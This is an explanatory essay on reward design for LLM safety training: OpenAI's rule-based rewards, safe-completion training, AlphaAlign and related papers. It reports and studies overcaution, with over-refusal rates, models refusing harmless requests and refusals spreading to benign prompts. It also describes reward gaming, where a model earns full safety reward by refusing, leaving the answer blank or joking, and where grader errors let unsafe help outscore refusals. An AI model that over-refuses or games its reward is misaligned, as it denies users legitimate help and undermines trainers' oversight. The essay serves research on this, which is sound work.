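- Developers can widen the gap between two particular kinds of answer, such as plain and judgmental refusals. Adding prompts strengthens every contrast on those prompts, including ones that the reward model gets wrong.
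- More prompts can cover more kinds of request. A larger reward on the same prompts can't.
- GRPO would cancel much of a change in the size of the RBR but not a change in the number of prompts. Mu and colleagues used PPO, so their results on reward size may not carry over.

### Correcting an over-cautious reward model

The RBR can also make a model less cautious. When the team added it to the reward model trained on human safety data, over-refusal fell from 24.7% to 8.3%. This reward model presumably scored refusals too highly on compliance prompts, and the fit corrected for this, as it did for the overrated bomb instructions in the worked example. The correction also raised unsafe content from 0.7% to 3.8%.

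The choice between the helpful-only reward model and the one with human safety data changed over-refusal by 20 percentage points without the RBR, but by only 2 points with it. This is good evidence that the RBR largely determined when the model refused, whichever reward model it was added to.

The team also tried this with a reward model trained on outdated safety data, and reports that the RBR improved safety and cut over-refusal by 10%. Here the appendix table matches the text when its headings are read as printed. The share of harmless prompts without a refusal rose from 80.1% to 90.8%, and the share of answers without unsafe content rose from 96.8% to 97.9%. These figures are less certain because their two rows may list them in a different order from the rest of the table.

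In another run, the team dropped the reward model's score on all safety-related prompts and used the RBR alone. The results barely changed. 94.1% of answers were free of unsafe content, and over-refusal was 8.7% instead of 6.3%. The reward model evidently had little effect on whether the trained model refused. It may still have affected the quality of answers to harmless prompts, which none of these tests measures.

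Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples of ideal answers also contributed. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the RBR without that fine-tuning was about as safe (95.8%), but it refused 11.2% of harmless prompts and used the ideal refusal style less often (61.7%).

### How good the grader has to be

The grader's average accuracy on the propositions was 44% for the smallest model tested, 68% and 75% for the next two, and 94% for the largest. The grader's size made little difference to the trained model's safety, but over-refusal fell as the grader got larger.

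The errors in the fitted rewards suggest why. With the smallest grader, the reward scored a faulty answer above the ideal one in 5% of comparisons on hard-refusal prompts but in 33% on compliance prompts. Even a poor grader produced a reward that favored refusing harmful requests, but that reward didn't reliably favor helping over refusing on harmless ones, so it did little to stop refusals from spreading to them.

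Accuracy on a single proposition can be misleading. When judging whether an answer states an inability to comply, the smallest grader was right 5.6% of the time and the next smallest 94.4%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if one grader always responded "yes" and the other always "no", so the 94.4% alone doesn't show that the second grader can recognize a refusal. But the reward uses the graders' probabilities, so the fit can still get some information from a grader that always gives the same answer.

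*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also reports that medium-sized graders struggle with complex instructions. To address this, the paper trains the grader with reinforcement learning before using it. Several frontier models score a set of answers on each criterion, and the grader learns to match their median score.

Even with a good grader, an RBR needs rules that can be stated clearly. Mu and colleagues say their method suits behavior that can be divided into explicit, easily judged propositions, and would be harder to apply to tasks like writing a good essay. On harmless prompts, they used the RBR mainly to discourage refusals and other obvious faults, and relied mostly on the reward model to judge quality.

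### Evidence from outside OpenAI

The automatic safety tests use the same propositions and the same kind of grader as the reward, though they use different prompts and turn each probability into a yes or no without the fitted weights. If the grader fails to detect some kind of unsafe content, training won't discourage it and the tests won't count it. The human evaluation and two other automatic judges on WildChat provide a check on the main comparison, and for the RBR model all three automatic judges' results are within a percentage point of each other. The experiments on reward size and number of prompts have no such check.

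The policy in the experiments covered only erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. OpenAI says it has used RBRs since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini, and that it planned to use them in later models. It gives no results for those products that separate the RBR's effect from that of the rest of their training.

The closest later work, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), changes the method too much to count as a test of it. Li, Gao and colleagues start with 100 safety rules and train a model to select five for each pair of answers, favoring rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differ most. A language model scores both answers on those five rules, and the answer with the higher average is labeled as preferred in the reward model's training data. The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward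 model had the highest safety score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, in January 2025.

This puts the rules back into comparisons, the step that Mu and colleagues wanted to skip. The reward model is trained only on which answer won each pair, so the size of the reward gap again depends on that training, and developers lose the direct control over it that the hinge loss gave them. In return, they don't need to run a grader on every answer during reinforcement learning.

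Independent replications of OpenAI's main comparison are hard to find. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) makes public the program that fits the weights, some example data, and the 518 hand-labeled answers that the team used to tune the grader's instructions. Outsiders can use these to test a grader or fit an RBR to their own reward model, but they can't rerun the reinforcement learning because the models and most of the prompts are internal to OpenAI.

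## What changes when safe help is rewarded instead of refusal?

OpenAI's rule-based rewards treated a brief refusal with nothing added as the ideal answer to a request for malware. In August 2025, OpenAI published *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, which describes a method called safe-completion training. This method gives such a refusal a low reward and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety policy. OpenAI used it for GPT-5.

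### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, then comply fully or refuse. The paper illustrates the weakness with two requests for the same details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained this way, answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the more suspicious-sounding one. GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the neutral request, but pointed to professional standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for equipment vendors.

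Requests like these are dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. To handle them, OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. The test used to be whether the user wanted advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but no usable instructions. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

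Training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The team gives a reasoning model each prompt and the relevant policy, records its reasoning and answer, and trains the new model to produce both from the prompt alone. The new model learns three kinds of answer: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

### Multiplying two scores

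In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer to a safety-related prompt. The safety score s is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1 and covers two kinds of help. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being, for instance by suggesting alternatives or explaining a refusal. A high value of either is enough for a high h. The reward is the product

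r = h · s.

Here is an invented example for one harmful request.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Safe partial help | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Full unsafe help | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0, but at intermediate scores the product lets the model trade safety for helpfulness. If a more detailed answer raises h from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers s from 1 to 0.8, the reward rises from 0.7 to 0.72. A minor violation increases the reward whenever helpfulness goes up by a larger factor than safety goes down.

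### Gradient after the unsafe answers have gone

If every safe answer gets a reward of 1 and every unsafe one gets 0, safety prompts stop supplying gradient once the model gives only safe answers. With the product reward, safe partial help still scores 0.5 more than a bare refusal, so these prompts can keep supplying gradient. This follows from the formula, but OpenAI didn't publish measurements of the gradient or the reward spread.

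In the batch with 10% safety prompts, suppose the helpfulness prompts keep their gap of 0.75 and the model gives the better answer to half of them. If it splits its answers to harmful requests evenly between bare refusals and partial help, the safety prompts contribute 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0125, or about 7% of the gradient. If it gives a bare refusal 99% of the time, their share falls to 0.3%. A model that has learned to refuse everything harmful would therefore be slow to start learning to help safely. The supervised stage should prevent this, since it teaches the model to write all three kinds of answer.

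Once the model nearly always gives partial help, the share falls again, to about 1.5% if half of that help scores 0.7 and half scores 0.8.

A large safety share also no longer means that training is making the model more cautious. Once the model has stopped giving unsafe answers, the safety prompts push it away from bare refusals. This effect could spread to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, just as refusal does under ordinary safety training, and so reduce over-refusal. It could also make the model more willing to engage with harmful requests that the safety reward model scores incorrectly.

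The endpoint of training also changes. For example, before reinforcement learning, a model might give full unsafe help 90% of the time, a bare refusal 9% and partial help 1%. For a fully flexible policy with β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy gives these results.

| Answer | Before | Reward for safety only | Product reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe help | 90% | 0.04% | 7% |
| Bare refusal | 9% | 90% | 5% |
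| Safe partial help | 1% | 10% | 88% |

The reward for safety alone scores refusals and partial help equally, so refusals stay nine times as common. The product reward makes partial help the usual answer but leaves more unsafe help, because the best safe answer scores only 0.7 above the unsafe one instead of 1. Halving β brings unsafe answers below 0.01%. But if the model never writes partial help, the product reward leaves 58% of its answers unsafe at β = 0.1 and 15% at β = 0.05, because a bare refusal scores only 0.2 above full unsafe help. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes writing partial help.

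### OpenAI's comparison with refusal training

OpenAI trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. The only difference was that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. The team also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two thirds of them about illicit behavior. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

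In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The full-point gain on malicious prompts comes partly from the rating scale, which gives a bare refusal a 1, safety education a 2, and concrete alternatives a 3. The training reward favors much the same things, so a model that adds a few useful suggestions to every refusal will score higher. A higher score doesn't show whether users with bad intentions find those suggestions helpful.

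Human reviewers provide a more independent check. For each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, OpenAI showed three to five reviewers pairs of answers but not its policy.

| | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The proportion of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

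The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe on these prompts, and the one rewarded for safe help scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

The one regression in the controlled pair was on malicious prompts about illicit behavior, where the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers. The team thinks these extra failures were probably low in severity. A reward that lets the model trade a minor violation for more helpfulness would likely produce such failures, although the team doesn't make this connection.

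The controlled comparison is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores, because safe-completion training also changed the fine-tuning examples. OpenAI reports no run that added the two scores instead.

### What OpenAI described in 2026

The term "safe completion" has stayed in use longer than the published formula. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still lists the main safety tests under "Disallowed Content", but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the corresponding tests under "Safe Completions" and uses a "safe completion rate" as the main measure. That rate depends only on whether the answer and the model's actions are allowed, so a bare refusal would pass. OpenAI tests for unnecessary refusals separately, and reports that Astra does better on both measures than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

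OpenAI's general description of training in the two cards doesn't mention a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, so it's unclear from the cards whether OpenAI still uses that reward.

OpenAI still trains models to refuse. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving disallowed help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also trained Astra to be more conservative about what it helps with when it has flagged a user as high risk. The 2025 method considered a user's stated intentions, but its published reward has no term for who is asking.

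### Separate rewards against a single one

Safe-completion training applies two scores to the same answer. A simpler option is to score answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared this with using one general preference reward for both kinds of prompt, as ordinary RLHF does.

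The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason before answering. For harmful prompts, the reward came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates an answer's harmfulness in several categories. The reward was 1 if every rating was below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the highest rating. For harmless prompts, the reward was a general reward model's score, converted to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and varied the fraction of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%.

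When the team trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon stopped rising, answers became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. The safety reward did not favor better answers. The team points out that a model could earn the full reward on a question about Molotov cocktails by refusing, leaving the answer blank, or remarking that cocktails are sweet.

As one remedy, the team added harmless prompts with their own helpfulness reward. As another, they used the general reward model on the harmful prompts. They also combined the two, using the general reward model to score answers to an even mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. This combined version is the closest to ordinary RLHF.

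All of these versions gave nearly the same trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. The separate rewards covered a wider range of that trade-off, so the team could make the model considerably safer by accepting more refusals. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the separate rewards give a better trade-off, but this experiment supports only the claim that the range is wider.

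The wider range makes sense because, with separate rewards, the model learns only safety from harmful prompts, so adding more of them reliably makes it more cautious. A general preference reward also rewards helpfulness on those prompts, which weakens the effect of adding them. GRPO removes differences in scale between the two rewards, so the number of prompts becomes the main control.

Other changes did improve the trade-off. Adding harmless prompts that looked harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Training the model to reason before answering gave better results than the same reinforcement learning without reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* later reported an even better trade-off with another model of the same size. Its method rewards segments of the model's output separately, and the model learns to think through a risky request instead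 of cutting its reasoning short. If these results hold for larger models, a single reward may limit how precisely developers can choose the balance between safety and helpfulness, but it may not make the best achievable balance much worse.

### A bonus that can't be negative

Adding a helpfulness reward can weaken the reward against over-refusal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, designed a bonus to prevent this.

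On a harmful prompt, the model gets a fixed number of points for refusing. On a harmless prompt, it loses the same number for refusing. The program recognizes refusals by matching standard phrases, and developers only have to label each prompt as harmful or harmless. (There are also points for using the right format, which the example below leaves out.)

The bonus applies only to harmless prompts. The model writes several answers, and a reward model scores how helpful they are. The program normalizes these scores within the group, as in GRPO. It then replaces negative results with 0 and gives refusals no bonus.

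Suppose one of four answers is a refusal, the raw scores are as shown, and refusing costs 1 point.

| Answer | Raw score | Normalized | Reward with the bonus kept at 0 or above | Reward if the bonus could be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | −1.26 | −1 | −1 |
| Poor answer | 2 | −0.63 | 0 | −0.63 |
| Fair answer | 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Good answer | 5 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Keeping the bonus at 0 or above guarantees that any attempt to help scores at least 1 point more than a refusal. Without that rule, the poor answer would score only 0.37 points more than the refusal. If the penalty for refusing were also reduced to 0.5 points, the poor answer would score below the refusal, and the model could learn to refuse questions that it answers badly.

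Zhang and colleagues cut the success rate of one automated attack on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 68% to 5% in under 200 training steps. The model also answered more of the harmless test requests (91% instead of 89%). But the method didn't remove the trade-off for every model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered fewer harmless requests after training (93% instead of 96%), and a Llama model lost 8.3 points on a mathematics test.

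The team found that removing the bonus reduced the models' general abilities, while keeping it didn't make them less safe. They credit part of this to the rule against negative bonuses. But they removed the whole bonus, so the experiment doesn't show what that rule contributes.

AlphaAlign doesn't reward safe help on harmful requests. A useful partial answer to such a request gets no more credit than full unsafe help if it lacks a standard refusal phrase. Once the model refuses every harmful prompt in the correct format, its answers to those prompts all get the same reward. On harmless prompts, the normalized bonus keeps the spread of rewards from shrinking as the answers become more alike.

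### Adding the scores instead

A developer can also reward safe help on harmful prompts by adding the scores instead of multiplying them. In the earlier example, partial help would still score 0.5 more than a bare refusal. The remaining gradient therefore comes from rewarding safe help, and doesn't require multiplication.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward responses to harmful prompts using a weighted sum of four scores. Three cover the safety of the reasoning and the answer, and whether the two agree. The fourth rewards constructive advice alongside a clear refusal. Before reinforcement learning, they discard prompts on which the model already scores so highly that little gradient remains. Because the total includes the advice score, a prompt that the model refuses safely but without advice could stay in the training set. They report better safety and less over-refusal on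 models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. They also changed the gradients to protect reasoning ability, so the results don't isolate the effect of rewarding advice.

When a reward combines several scores, poorly chosen weights can make training unstable. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model for text and images that can ask clarifying questions before it answers. The training reward adds points for safety and helpfulness and subtracts them for refusing harmless requests. In early experiments, the team gave safety and the over-refusal penalty about the same weight, and the model swung back and forth between refusing too much and complying with harmful requests. The team then made the safety weight much larger.

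Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores leaves no weights to tune, but developers still have to choose how to balance the two. Unsafe help earns a reward of 0, so the helpfulness score they give a bare refusal, whether 0.2 or 0.6, determines how far the refusal ranks above it. If that score were 0, a bare refusal would earn the same reward as instructions for a bomb.

### When the safety score is wrong

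A grader can easily recognize a bare refusal, but partial help on a risky topic is harder to judge because the grader has to decide whether a particular detail would make it easier to cause harm. The more a model tries to help, the more of these decisions the grader has to make.

Because the reward is s times h, an error in s changes the reward by that error times h. Errors in s therefore matter most for the most helpful answers. An error of 0.3 changes the reward by 0.3 for full help but by only 0.06 for a bare refusal.

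Suppose the grader wrongly gives full unsafe help a safety score of 1 in a fraction m of cases, and 0 in the rest. Under the product reward, unsafe help then gets an average reward of m. That is more than a bare refusal gets if the error rate is above 20%, and more than safe partial help gets if it is above 70%. With a reward for safety alone, unsafe help could never get more reward than refusing. With the sum h + 3s, it would get more than a bare refusal only above a 73% error rate. Explaining refusals well makes the product reward more tolerant of grader errors, because a refusal with h = 0.6 raises the threshold from 20% to 60%.

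If the grader errs in the other direction and gives safe partial help a safety score of 0.25, the reward for that help falls from 0.7 to 0.175, slightly less than the reward for a bare refusal. The model would then learn to over-refuse again, turning down requests it could have helped with.

OpenAI has reported mistakes of this kind in its evaluations. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it traced one low safety score to requests to translate text containing disallowed material, a type of translation its policies permit. In the GPT-5.6 card, it warns that automatic labels for disallowed content may be imprecise, especially for rare behavior. OpenAI used these graders to evaluate finished models, and the ones used in training may be better or worse. But a grader's mistakes matter more in training, because reinforcement learning reinforces any type of answer the grader overrates.

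To reduce such errors, Sun and colleagues have a second language model write guidance for the grader on each prompt, listing harmful content and safe advice. OpenAI's human evaluation is the best evidence that grader errors didn't undo the benefits of its own method, because reviewers who had never seen the policy still rated the safe-completion model's answers slightly safer than the refusal-trained model's.

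The published reward scores one answer at a time, so even a perfect score for each answer would miss harm that builds up over several answers, such as a series of broad overviews that together amount to instructions. For Astra, OpenAI tests conversations in which no single message reveals a harmful purpose and adds a safeguard outside the model that combines warning signs from different conversations.
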